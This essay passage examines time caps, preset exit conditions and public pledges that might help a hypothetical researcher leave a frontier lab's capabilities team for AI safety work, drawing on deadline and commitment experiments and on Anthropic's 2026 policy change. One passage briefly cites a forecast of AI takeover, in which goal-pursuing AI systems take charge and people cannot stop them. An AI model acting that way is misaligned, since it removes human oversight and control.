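Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, and many of those who worry about AI risk belong to it. In one attempt to count how many members drift away, Joey Savoie, a co-founder of the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, published *Empirical data on value drift* in 2018, a tally of 38 people he had known in the movement in 2013. By his judgement, roughly half were no longer nearly as involved five years later, and the more committed were somewhat more likely to have stayed involved.

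In *How Long Do EAs Stay in EA?* (2019), Peter Hurford used the movement's surveys to estimate that roughly 60% of people are still involved after four or five years. People who leave a movement mostly stop answering its surveys, so he had to infer departures from missing responses, and some of those people may just have skipped the survey that year.

If people left at a steady rate, these figures would mean losing between a tenth and an eighth of them each year, or a fifth to a quarter over the two years of Ruth's plan. That alone would limit *p*, the chance in the opening calculation that she moves to safety work, to at most 80%. The estimate is very rough. Savoie's sample was one man's acquaintances, and he decided for himself who had drifted. Both counts also measure involvement rather than values. They can include someone who left the movement because she had a baby or disliked its meetings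 but cares about AI risk as much as before, and miss someone who attends every conference while working happily on larger training runs. Neither count includes a comparison with people who worked at AI labs, so they can't show whether the labs make drift more likely.

### Selection, persuasion and conformity

Suppose a survey found that people with five years on a training team worry less about AI than new recruits do. The most worried people might already have resigned, which could produce this result without anyone changing their mind. Such *selection* would still affect Ruth, because each resignation leaves her with fewer colleagues who share her concerns. The long-serving staff might also have been *persuaded* by good reasons, such as seeing safety methods work better than they expected. Or they might have *conformed*, adopting their colleagues' views because disagreeing every day is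 tiring and can make a person unpopular.

Surveying the same people more than once can separate selection from a change of mind, if researchers also track those who leave. Stover's survey and Savoie's tally partly do this, but neither shows why people changed. The expert who said that lab staff "have or develop" optimistic views left both possibilities open, as does Marks's remark about senior staff.

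Persuasion is hard to tell from conformity. When Vendrov lost arguments with his colleagues, he could not easily tell at the time whether they were right, they were better at arguing, or he was giving way because he admired them. Zarkesh's change of view after leaving suggests earlier conformity, but new evidence from outside the company could also have caused it.

*With a Little Help from My (Random) Friends* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2013) examined how classmates influence Harvard Business School students' decisions to start businesses. The school assigns students to sections, so they don't choose their classmates. Sections that happened to have more students who had already started a business produced fewer new entrepreneurs, the opposite of what we would expect if students simply copied their classmates. The drop was entirely in businesses that failed. The most likely explanation is that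 experienced classmates talked people out of bad ideas.

This gives some support to the hopeful view that ambitious people learn from their peers rather than just imitate them. It applies only partly to Ruth. Businesses that fail do so visibly and within a few years, so former founders have had their mistakes corrected. Her colleagues on the training team have had no such correction about whether their work makes a catastrophe more likely, and most of them would be very unhappy to learn that it does.

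A lab could ask new researchers, in confidence, how dangerous they think AI is, how long they plan to stay and what would make them leave, then ask them again two years later, including those who have left. The answers would distinguish changes in researchers' views from differences in who joins and who leaves. If people also gave different answers in front of their team than in private, that would suggest conformity. No lab seems to have published such a survey.

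## Time caps

A *time cap* is a date, fixed in advance, by which a person will have left. Ruth already has one, January 2029, but it has little force because she can move it whenever she wants to wait another month. How well a cap works depends mostly on what she would have to do to break it.

### From a private date to a signed contract

The weakest cap is a date Ruth keeps to herself, since she can break it by doing nothing. *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) suggested that people may take private deadlines less seriously than announced ones and so move them more easily. If Ruth gives her two friends the date in writing, breaking it becomes slightly awkward. She should also tell them when she will start applying for jobs and when she will give notice. Those dates come months before the cap, so a friend who sees her miss one still has time to act.

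A fixed-term contract that ends on 31 January 2029 is stronger, because Ruth would have to sign a new one to stay. A *secondment*, in which one employer lends a worker to another for a set time, can also make leaving the default, but only if the safety group is the lender. If a safety institute employed Ruth and sent her to the lab for two years, she would return to the institute by default. A secondment from the lab to the institute would let her try safety work easily, but would then return her to the training team. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in a 2026 interview with the organization that more and more fellowships take people into the field for three months, a year or sometimes two. If Ruth took one while on leave from the lab, rather than resigning first, she would also return to the lab by default.

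It is unclear how often a frontier lab would agree to any of this. No lab seems to have published how many of its training researchers are on fixed terms or on loan from a safety group, and a lab that has spent two years teaching a researcher its methods has good reason to keep her.

The strongest cap is a later job that Ruth has already accepted, because she has finished the applications and interviews, which are much of the burden of leaving. In the earlier example, that burden was 20 units, and she would go if it was below 16. If job hunting makes up 5 of the 20, a signed offer lowers the burden to 15, which is enough. Even if it stayed at 20, a month's delay seemed to gain her only 0.8, and the awkwardness of asking the institute for a later start could easily outweigh that. But few employers will hold a post open for two years. Ruth is more likely to sign six months before she leaves,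 and she still has to want the job by then.

### Save More Tomorrow

The best-known test of using inertia to support a plan comes from retirement saving. The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a scheme in which employees agree, well before their next pay rise, to put part of their future rises into their pensions. Joining costs them nothing that day, and their take-home pay doesn't fall later because the higher contributions start with the rise. Contributions go up with each rise until they reach a preset limit, unless the employee asks to stop. In a passage that the University of Rochester quotes, Thaler and Benartzi write that the scheme takes the tendency that makes people postpone saving and "puts it to use".

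Thaler and Benartzi reported the results in *Save More Tomorrow* (2004). At the first company to try the scheme, 78% of the employees offered it joined, and 80% of those were still in it after the fourth pay rise. Over 40 months their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay. The company made the offer to people who had just turned down advice to save more immediately, so it reached the kind of people who put things off. It did not choose them at random, and some might have saved more anyway, but probably not four times as much.

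Employees could leave the scheme at any time, but most never did. This is encouraging for a fixed-term contract, which Ruth could also undo with a signature. But the scheme had advantages that her contract lacks. The payroll office made each increase automatically and the savers' pay never fell, whereas Ruth will have to find a new job herself and take a pay cut. No one at the company had a reason to talk employees out of saving, but Ruth's manager may well offer her a better contract in December 2028. She could copy one part of the scheme closely by putting every pay rise at the lab into savings, so that she never gets used to living on more than a safety group would pay.

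### Experiments with self-imposed deadlines

If Ruth can't get a contract or an early offer, she has only a date she set herself. Ariely and Wertenbroch tested such dates with 99 professionals on a semester-long course at MIT, who each had to write three short papers. The instructor gave one class evenly spaced deadlines, let the other choose its own, and took 1% off a paper's grade for each day it was late. Choosing an early deadline brought no advantage, since students could hand papers in early anyway and nobody received feedback before the end of the course. Still, only 27% of those who chose their own deadlines set all three for the last day, and on average the class set the first one 42 days before the end. The class with evenly spaced deadlines got better grades, 88.8 against 85.7, but because both classes had deadlines, the study can't show whether a self-imposed deadline is better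 than none.

In a second study, Ariely and Wertenbroch paid 60 students 10 cents for each error they found in three long, meaningless texts, and deducted $1 for each day a text was late. Some students had to hand in one text every week, some had to hand in all three at the end of three weeks, and the rest chose their own dates within the three weeks. Students with weekly deadlines found the most errors and spent the most time on the task, 84 minutes on average. Those who chose their own dates came second on both measures, averaging 70 minutes, and those with only a final deadline came last, averaging 51.

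This result did not replicate. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, repeated the proofreading study with 124 people and doubled the payments and penalties. About nine in ten of those who could set early deadlines did so, but the three groups did not differ detectably in errors found, days late or earnings. A nearly identical run with 120 people a year earlier had given virtually the same results.

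The same two economists had already found little benefit from deadlines in a different experiment. Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, asked students at New York University to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 meaningless strings of letters. Some had two weeks to do three lists, at $15 each. Students completed 47% of the lists with only a final deadline, 41% with evenly spaced deadlines, and 37% when they could set their own. The difference between 47% and 37% was statistically significant, so letting students set deadlines seems to have reduced how much they completed.

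Other students had a week to do a single list for $20, which is closer to Ruth's case because she has to leave only once. Of those who could set an earlier deadline, 57% finished, compared with 46% of those who couldn't. With 81 students, that difference could easily be chance, and the students who set a deadline did no better than those who could have but didn't. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011) also found no benefit from weekly targets when they offered students $95 for 75 hours of study over five weeks. Hyndman and Bisin report that more than 60% of the students in that study without targets finished, compared with about 40% of those with them.

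Some of the disagreement may arise because late proofreading still earned money in the 2002 study, while a late list earned nothing. The students with lists were also far too confident, putting their chance of finishing all the work at 83% to 91% on average. In the three-list groups, students who started a list within hours of its deadline had a less than 50% chance of completing it, compared with 70% or more for those who started at least a week ahead. Early deadlines got students to start sooner, but with less time left before the deadline to find a mistake.

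This can't explain the failed replication, which kept the daily penalty and paid for partial work. Hyndman and Bisin did not have the original instructions and moved the task online, and either difference might matter. A simpler explanation is that the original study, with about 20 people in each group, overstated the effect or found one by luck. The original study also doesn't mention anyone dropping out, whereas no group in the replication submitted more than about half of its texts. Hyndman and Bisin add that the average payments in the original don't match its stated payment rule. Their replication deserves more weight because it was larger and they registered its methods in advance.

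The findings are less discouraging for Ruth than they look, because the experiments mainly measured how much people finished and how well, and she mostly needs to act sooner. Hyndman and Bisin accept that early deadlines get people to finish tasks earlier. However, the experimenters enforced those deadlines, and nobody will enforce Ruth's. She therefore has little reason to rely on a date alone, but a fairly good reason to start early. To leave in January 2029, she should be applying by the spring of 2028, so that she has time to try again if she is rejected.

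### How long the cap should be

A longer stay teaches Ruth more but leaves less time to use it. Suppose a year of safety work is worth 1 unit if she goes straight into it, and that each year at the lab raises this by 0.5. After *t* years at the lab, a year of her safety work is worth 1 + 0.5*t*. Let *T* be the number of years, counted from today, in which such work still matters, and let *h* be the harm done by each year of capabilities work, in the same units. Her total contribution is

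(1 + 0.5*t*)(*T* − *t*) − *ht*.

One more year at the lab adds 0.5 to the value of each of the *T* − *t* years that remain. It also costs her a year of safety work, worth 1 + 0.5*t*, and does harm *h*. The total is greatest where the gain and the loss are equal, at

*t* = 0.5*T* − 1 − *h*.

If this comes out negative, she shouldn't go to the lab at all. The table gives the best length of stay in years.

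| Years left (*T*) | No harm (*h* = 0) | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much a year at a frontier lab improves later safety work. The upper limit on her stay depends less on them. If each year at the lab adds *g* instead of 0.5, the best stay is *T*/2 − (1 + *h*)/(2*g*), which is never more than half of the remaining time, however fast she learns. Counting what she would learn in the safety job makes the best stay even shorter.

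Two years is the right length for Ruth if she has six years left and her work does no harm. If it does harm, she needs two more years for each unit of *h*. Some well-informed people think she has much less than six years left. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). A few days later he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow, and the risk of a takeover in that year at nearer 10% than 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If he is right about superintelligence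 and development doesn't slow, there is about a one-in-three chance that it will arrive during Ruth's first year on the training team.

Christiano was describing a risk, and did not say that safety work will be pointless after three years. But suppose Ruth plans on only three years in which safety work is useful. Her best stay in capabilities work is then six months, which gives a total of 3.125 units, compared with 3 if she goes straight into safety work. The numbers are too rough to take such a small gain seriously. Staying for the two years she planned would give only 2 units, even if her capabilities work did no harm.

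In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd described three scenarios: AI systems able to do AI research themselves might arrive within a couple of years, they might arrive in the early 2030s, or progress might stall for decades. He noted that many people focus on the shortest scenario because the world would be least prepared for it, which makes each person's work count for more. But he argued that people early in their careers can often do far more after some years of experience, perhaps 10 or 100 times more for someone who has spent ten years rising in government. He concluded that most people shouldn't treat the future as "three years or nothing", and that younger people should generally aim at the middle scenario.

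The formula can show how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose Ruth thinks that two years and ten years are equally likely, and ignore harm. If she leaves after four years, she contributes nothing in the short case and 18 in the long one, an average of 9. If she leaves after one year, she contributes 1.5 or 13.5, an average of 7.5, so the longer stay is better. But if safety work is worth three times as much in the short case, leaving after one year also averages 9. Her choice between one year and four therefore depends on whether the multiplier is above or below three, which she can only guess.

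Todd's argument for experience is weaker for Ruth than for his government official, because AI may soon do the work she is learning. He cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who estimated a 60% chance of automated AI research and development by the end of 2028, a month before she plans to leave. Knowing how to make training runs efficient may be worth much less by then, though she would still have her savings, her contacts and her knowledge of how labs make decisions. Someone who takes these forecasts seriously should first ask whether the job is worth taking, and if it is, should probably set a cap of a year or less.

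### How caps fail

The most likely excuse for missing the date is one more model release. Suppose that in January 2029 Ruth's team is six weeks from finishing a large training run, and leaving would let down people she likes. Under the formula, the loss is half the square of the overrun in years, so staying three extra months would reduce her contribution by only about 0.03 units out of the 8 she would make with six years left. But another run will follow this one, and eight such extensions would add up to two years and reduce her contribution by 2 units, a quarter of the total. A better rule is to extend only if her estimates of *T*, *h* or what she is learning have changed. If they haven't, the formula gives the same leaving date in 2029 as it did in 2027, and she should have allowed for the unfinished run by giving notice earlier.

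A promotion shortly before the date is harder to resist, because it may give her more influence and let her learn things that a junior researcher can't. But a more senior researcher also does more to advance capabilities, and each additional unit of *h* shortens the best stay by a year. A later date is justified only if the new post speeds up her learning enough to make up for this. She could ask for the promotion to be decided after January, but she would have to tell her manager about the cap, and she might then lose the interesting projects she came for.

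She may also reach the date and find no safety job open. Todd warned that many of these jobs are very competitive, and he advised people who get no offers to spend a year or two building a useful skill somewhere else, such as at a start-up, in government or in another cause. Ruth can use this as her fallback if the cap commits her to ending her capabilities work by the date, whether or not she has a safety job. The cap then limits the harm even if it fails to get her into safety work, whereas a cap that required a safety job first would let every rejection extend her stay at the lab.

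Even a time cap that a researcher keeps can make her stay too long. If her lab abandons its safety commitments in March 2028, she may tell herself that she agreed to stay until January. The cap needs to be the latest date she will leave, and she also needs conditions that would make her leave sooner.

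## Preset exit conditions

An exit condition lets Ruth decide, before the job has had much chance to change her mind, what would make her leave earlier than January 2029. The hard part is wording it so that she will notice when it comes true and can't easily explain it away.

### From a condition to a tripwire

AI companies have tried to bind themselves in a similar way with *if-then commitments*. A company promises to have certain protections in place if one of its models gains a particular dangerous ability, and to delay the model if those protections aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

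Karnofsky's main example is a model that can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He makes this testable by describing the novice (a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, no relevant expertise) and setting the threshold at a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10%. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which novices use the model to make and release a real weapon, so developers rely on easier tests, such as questions about biology. They can leave a buffer by acting when the results suggest that the ability is near. A company that can't yet protect the model must not release or even store it, and boards and outside auditors can check that the company complies. Karnofsky also accepts that early commitments may need an escape clause for cases such as a developer without such rules being about to build something more capable.

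Ruth's condition needs most of the same parts. She can't directly test whether her lab is still careful, so she has to choose an event that would be a good sign that it isn't, and that either has or hasn't happened on a given day. She has to name an observer, preferably someone outside the lab, and set dates for this person to check. She also has to write down what she will do and how soon. Finding a job takes months, so she needs a buffer. An early sign should start her applications even if it isn't serious enough to make her resign.

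She needs a list of excuses that won't count, rather than an escape clause. She can predict most of them in 2027: a competitor did the same thing first, the new policy allows it, the training run ends in six weeks, she will have more influence if she stays. If she thinks one of these would really justify staying, she should write it in now as an exception. The others will be more embarrassing to use once she has rejected them in writing.

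### Hard lines and soft lines

The Anthropic employee who published some of his exit conditions added more after he joined, as new subjects came up. He would leave if he came to think that Anthropic was bad for the world on balance, or if he lost trust in its leaders' integrity. He would also leave if the company severely or wilfully violated its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risk, or misled the public about that policy. His last condition is that he would leave if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board, were abolished without a good replacement. He also resolved not to count his pay or the donations he has pledged as a reason to stay or keep quiet.

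He calls some of his lines hard, meaning that he leaves if an event happens, and others soft, meaning that he leaves if he judges that something has become true. The published items depend more on his judgement than they appear to. Anyone can see whether the trust still exists, but he has to decide whether its replacement is good and which violations are severe.

Soft lines cover things that nobody thought of beforehand, but they rely on judgement, which two years among colleagues may have changed. Ruth can limit this problem by tying a soft line to set dates. Every January and July, she could write a page on whether her lab is doing more good than harm and send it to a friend before rereading the previous one.

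lovkush, a blogger concerned about AI risk, proposed something similar in *When would you leave Anthropic?* (2026), after meeting a capabilities researcher from the company at a party. lovkush suggested that lab researchers should publish their red lines. The researcher replied that people would just copy and paste a standard statement with no consequences. lovkush then suggested a public statement every six months that one has reflected on the risks and benefits and decided to stay or to leave, and finally a private conversation every six months. The researcher disliked that too, expecting an inquisition, but had no good argument against it by the end. Asked whether AI could cause human extinction within the next few decades, the researcher answered at once that of course it could.

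This is one conversation, which lovkush admits to remembering badly, but the researcher's objection is a good one. A public list is easy to write if nobody checks it, and a list that many people share will probably contain only lines that companies are unlikely to cross. Someone who is procrastinating can sincerely write "stay" in every six-monthly statement, so the statement works better alongside a few hard lines than in place of them.

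### Three conditions for Ruth

Ruth's first attempts at exit conditions are all soft. The table turns each of them into something that she or a friend can check.

| Vague condition | Event | Who checks, and when | What follows | Excuses that don't count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll leave if the lab stops caring about safety." | The lab breaks or deletes its January 2027 promise to publish a safety report with every major model. | A friend outside the lab, using a saved copy, after each release and every quarter | Ruth gives notice within 30 days. | "A rival did it first." "The new policy allows it." |
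| "I'll leave if I'm not learning anything useful." | Ruth spends fewer than ten working days on a safety project in each of two successive quarters. | Ruth, from her calendar, on the last Friday of the quarter | She applies for three safety jobs within two weeks. | "We're in the middle of a run." "I've been promised a project next quarter." |
| "I'll leave if I start fooling myself." | Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe has fallen by a third, and she can't name a new argument or finding that explains it. | Ruth, every six months, before a friend shows her the old estimates | She discusses it with two people outside the lab, and gives notice if she still has no explanation after a month. | "Everyone here thinks so." "I just understand it better now." |

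The second and third conditions are about Ruth herself, so they can be met even if the lab behaves well. This is useful because her plan can fail without any scandal. The safety project is a *minimum target*. If she took the job to get better at safety work, half a year without any suggests she is developing other skills instead. When this condition is met, she sends out applications rather than resigning, because one busy half-year is fairly weak evidence.

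The third condition is the easiest to cheat because a clever person surrounded by optimistic colleagues can nearly always find a new argument, as Vendrov's lost debates at Anthropic suggest. To make cheating harder, Ruth should write down her estimate and her main reasons for it in January 2027, and accept a new argument only if it addresses one of those reasons. She should do the same for her belief that leaving would do some good.

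Any sign will sometimes mislead her. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that her lab will become reckless. She expects a reckless lab to drop its promise about safety reports 80% of the time, and a careful lab to do so 10% of the time, perhaps because it has found something better. The probability that she sees the sign is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

In 0.16 of that 0.24 the lab really is reckless, so the sign is right two times out of three.

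This may be good enough to resign on. In the formula for time caps, with six years left and harmless work, leaving after one year instead of two reduces Ruth's contribution from 8 units to 7.5. If a year of her work at a reckless lab does *h* units of harm, leaving a year early gains *h* − 0.5 when the sign is right and loses 0.5 when it is wrong. If the sign is right two times in three, she gains on average when *h* is above 0.75, which is three quarters of what a year of safety work would be worth if she had gone straight into it. If the sign were right only one time in three, *h* would have to be above 1.5, and she would do better to treat the sign as a reason to start applying for other jobs. The same is true if she has no safety job to go to, because the calculation assumes that she starts safety work as soon as she leaves.

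### Experiments on deciding in advance

People who have put money or effort into a failing project often put in more, a tendency psychologists call *escalation of commitment*. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of stopping it in an imaginary business decision. One of the three that worked best was to set minimum targets and change course if the project missed them. Another was to make a bad outcome less threatening to the person responsible. Ruth could do this by telling her friends at the start that the plan may not work and that leaving after six months would be no disgrace.

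The study only weakly supports either idea. FORRT's replication database page, *Deescalation strategies*, lists one attempt to replicate it, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as a failure. They followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible, but they were testing whether it matters if people are held accountable for how they decide or for how things turn out. FORRT lists no attempt to replicate the result on minimum targets. Dunegan and co-authors tested two related suggestions in a working organisation. They found conditional support for having someone else make the later decision, but none for reducing the risk that the project would fail. The first finding is an argument for giving advisers a role.

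A study of investors comes closer to the idea of a tripwire. Investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. A *stop-loss order* lets them choose in advance a price at which the system automatically sells a falling share. In *The Causal Effect of Stop-Loss and Take-Gain Orders on the Disposition Effect*, Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2017) tested whether such orders reduce this tendency. In their laboratory experiment, 72 participants traded six invented assets whose prices rose by 6% or fell by 5% each round. One group could only buy and sell by hand. A second group also set upper and lower price limits at which the computer sold the asset. A third group set limits too, but the computer only told them when the price reached one and left the sale to them.

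Participants with automatic selling sold significantly more of their losing assets. Those who only received a reminder held on to theirs as much as people who had set no limits. This is discouraging for Ruth, because most exit conditions are reminders. Her friend can tell her that the lab has deleted its promise, but can't resign for her.

Automatic selling worked even though participants could easily reverse it. They could move their limits in any round, or set limits so extreme that they never took effect. They could also buy an asset back immediately at the price they had just received for it, but Fischbacher and colleagues report that they didn't use this to undo their losses. Ruth could copy this by leaving a signed resignation letter with a friend, who would send it to her manager if the lab broke its promise. She could withdraw the letter the same afternoon, but she would have to act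 in order to stay. We can only guess whether this would work for a job. The participants were students playing for about 17 euros, they had no colleagues to disappoint, and the researchers ran the reminder group in a separate session.

*If-then plans* have much more evidence behind them. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed that people are more likely to act on a goal if they link a particular situation to a response, such as "If I have finished breakfast, then I will take my pill." The situation then brings the action to mind, so they don't have to decide again. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. At that size, about three in four people with a plan do better than the average person without one. *The When and How of Planning* (2024), by Sheeran and colleagues,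 combined 642 tests and found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when they had a true if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were strongly motivated to reach the goal.

Most of this research concerns actions such as exercising, eating better or attending a medical appointment, which people already want to do and can do in an hour. Ruth can use an if-then plan for the first small step: "If my friend tells me that the promise has gone, then I will write to the safety institute that evening." These plans depend on motivation, which suggests that one will help if she is putting off leaving, but not much if she no longer wants to leave.

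None of these experiments involved a decision as large as leaving a job. Together, they support setting a minimum beforehand and making the first response as automatic as possible, but they don't show how often a researcher who has done both would resign.

### The policy change of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause development under preset conditions. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, and Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't provide them. The new policy allows more flexible responses instead. According to Semafor, one executive reasoned that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

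The employee's list named this policy, but he stayed after the company revised it. He argued in public that changing a policy is completely different from violating it. In his view, the new version suited the situation better than the old one, which wouldn't have led to good outcomes if the company had followed it. A bad revision might have met one of his other conditions for leaving, about harm to the world or trust in the leadership, but he didn't think this one did. His examples of serious violations included knowingly misleading content in a risk report, retaliation against someone who reports a breach, and breaking the promises about pausing that apply when Anthropic is in the lead.

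One critic replied that many people had understood the old policy as a firm promise, and that Anthropic had let them keep believing it. If so, the company had arguably misled the public, which was also on the employee's list. The employee read "violation" in its ordinary sense, and nothing suggests he did so in bad faith. But his condition depended on rules that the company could rewrite, whereas a condition such as "if Anthropic drops its promise to pause" would have required a decision that day.

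In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of Anthropic, who recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound them to a mast. After the policy changed, several employees explained themselves publicly. Drake Thomas described something like grief for the first version but thought the new one was better. He also counted himself among the employees who had acted poorly in the past, when many of them presented the commitments as more firm than they were. Sam Bowman defended the change and said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be. Mowshowitz doesn't report that either Thomas or Bowman had made the policy a condition for staying.

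It is hard to find anyone who left because of the change. Mrinank Sharma, who published his resignation letter in *Why I Left Anthropic*, worked his last day on 9 February, two weeks before the change. In the letter, he mentions constant pressure to set aside what matters most, but not the scaling policy. The change could still have influenced his decision, because Thomas says staff had been able to read drafts similar to the final version for at least three months. VKTR, a technology news site, names others who left in early 2026, including the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro, who announced in early February that he was moving to OpenAI.

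Shaya Zarkesh was still at Anthropic in February and quit about six months later. Yang (2026), in a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, writes that Zarkesh's letter cites the changed promise to pause as an example of competition weakening the company's safety limits. This is the closest public case to a tripwire resignation, but the six-month gap looks more like growing doubt. Jacob Coxon, the training researcher who resigned in September, joined after the change. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about what pressure to race would do in future.

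One person who had published a condition about the policy stayed and gave reasons. That case shows that a condition can look firm for years and then fail to cover the event that happens. Nobody seems to have said publicly that such a condition made them leave. This doesn't mean that preset conditions never work, because people with private conditions may have left quietly, and most employees may never have written any.

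Karnofsky himself argued for the change. By then he worked at Anthropic, and according to Mowshowitz he thought binding commitments were a mistake because nobody had known enough to choose them wisely. Thomas similarly found it extremely hard to specify sensible thresholds years ahead. Ruth has the same problem in 2027, but on a smaller scale, because she is looking two years ahead and a mistaken resignation would harm her much less than a mistaken pause would harm a company. She could also let herself revise her conditions, provided any change takes effect only six months later. She could then correct a badly chosen condition, but not one the lab is about to trigger.

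Later events complicated the meaning of the February change. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This would have given some reason to reconsider to someone who had left in February because they thought Anthropic would never hold back. But because the company paused voluntarily and can resume releases whenever it chooses, there would have been much less reason to reconsider for someone who left because they could no longer rely on its promises. Ruth should therefore write beside each condition what she would conclude if it were met.

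### Gradual changes, convenient readings and secrets

A lab can cross a line so gradually that there never seems to be a clear moment to leave. Zarkesh describes Anthropic as at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planning to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually seeing pushing forward as desirable. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critical post that similarly claims Anthropic had been quietly weakening its scaling policy, for instance by removing a commitment to plan for pauses.

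Suppose each revision removes a tenth of the protection that the previous version gave, and Ruth has promised to leave once a quarter of the protection is gone. If she compares each version only with the one before it, she never leaves. If she compares it with the one she saved in January 2027, she has to leave at the third revision, which keeps 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the original protection. Protection can't really be measured this way, but she can count how many of the original promises are still in force.

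*Reinterpretation* is harder to prevent because it can happen without dishonesty. When the event comes, Ruth will know more than she did in 2027, she will have good reasons to want to stay, and the wording will nearly always leave room for interpretation. The Anthropic employee gave his examples of a violation only after the policy had changed. Ruth should write hers at the start, giving two or three cases that would meet each condition and one that wouldn't. The cases that count should include repealing a promise. If she finds herself arguing about a word that her examples don't settle, she could treat the condition as met, because arguing is a sign that she wants to stay.

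Some of the most informative events are visible only inside a lab. Ruth might learn that her team had skipped a safety test, but her friend couldn't discover this and she might not be allowed to disclose it. Sharma wanted to share two internal documents about safety and transparency at Anthropic but said that confidentiality agreements prevented it. Public signs are easier to check, but they can come late, as in February, when staff had known of the drafts for months. Ruth therefore needs some conditions of each kind. She can number the secret ones and have her friend ask every quarter whether any has come true. If she says yes, her friend can hold her to the deadline without knowing what happened, but her friend can't tell whether a "no" is honest.

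## Public pledges, alone and together with others

Ruth has told two friends when she means to leave. She could instead announce on her website that she will be off the training team by 31 January 2029. A public pledge is free to make and needs nobody's permission, which may be why people who worry about AI labs so often propose one. But it binds Ruth only to the extent that she would lose something by breaking it.

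### How a public promise could hold her to the plan

The most obvious loss is to her reputation. If Ruth is still on the training team in February 2029, people who read her pledge may trust her less, and some of them run the groups she hopes to join. While she was only procrastinating, another month at the lab seemed to gain her just 0.8 units, so a little embarrassment should be enough to make her leave, provided somebody notices that she hasn't. If there is a one-in-ten chance in any month that anyone mentions the pledge, the embarrassment has to amount to 8 units to cancel a gain of 0.8. Few people note down a stranger's leaving date, so she would do better to ask a handful of readers to write to her on 1 February 2029.

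Her audience will also change. In 2027, most of the people whose respect she wants are outside the lab and hope she will leave. By 2029, she may mostly want the respect of colleagues who would be delighted if she stayed.

A promise can also work through her self-image. Someone who has explained in public why she ought to leave will find it uncomfortable to stay, even if every reader has forgotten. She can ease that discomfort by keeping her word, but also by deciding that she promised something slightly different.

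Several people in the same workplace who pledge together can create *common knowledge*, which Ruth can't do by herself. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Twenty people on a training team might each have doubts about their work and believe they are alone. If all twenty sign a public statement, any of them can bring up those doubts at lunch without seeming odd.

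A lab can read a researcher's public pledge, and it may not hire her if it knows she will leave in two years. She should still tell the lab about the pledge before she accepts the job, since a pledge that she has to hide from her employer isn't public.

### What the proposed pledges commit people to

An OpenAI researcher drafted a pledge for safety staff at the labs. Signers make an unconditional promise not to work on capabilities. They also promise to consider whether each project would do more good than harm, even if the lab calls it safety work, and to take it on only if it would. They acknowledge that capabilities work may bring promotion and respect more easily, and promise to resist that incentive. The researcher later added a promise to stay in touch with people outside the frontier labs whose views on safety the signer respects. The researcher has followed roughly these rules for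 five years at OpenAI without formally pledging to.

The researcher reads the rules as forbidding even direct work on improving reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on people's ratings that made models both better behaved and easier to sell. One reader objected that contributions to capabilities are easier to see than contributions to safety, so signers would give up a lot of safety to avoid a little harm. Future alignment methods will probably also make models more useful, and in this reader's view people who refuse to work on such methods will have no influence on how safe the models are.

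Another reader suggested a looser promise to take only projects close to the most useful thing one could be doing, counting any boost to capabilities as a harm. Someone replied that the original was better, because people tend to overestimate the good they do and underestimate the harm, and a flat rule could correct for that. Another objection was that the pledge gives signers a motive to persuade themselves their work is harmless. This weakens the case for the flat rule, because the signer decides what counts as capabilities work. The rule would be stronger if each signer listed the projects she would refuse, as the researcher did when asked about human feedback.

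Ruth would break this pledge on her first day at the lab. It could still be useful to her in 2029 if she moves to a safety team in the same company, where she will be close to her old capabilities work.

Luc Brinkman's AI Safety Pledge is easier to check because its fallback is donating 10% of income, and donations leave receipts. Brinkman also imagines something like a virtual career coach to follow up on people's intentions. But his text covers "the coming years" without giving an end date, and he concedes that safety work may be hard to define. The fallback could also make it easier for Ruth to stay, since she could remain on the training team, give away a tenth of her salary and truthfully say she had kept her pledge.

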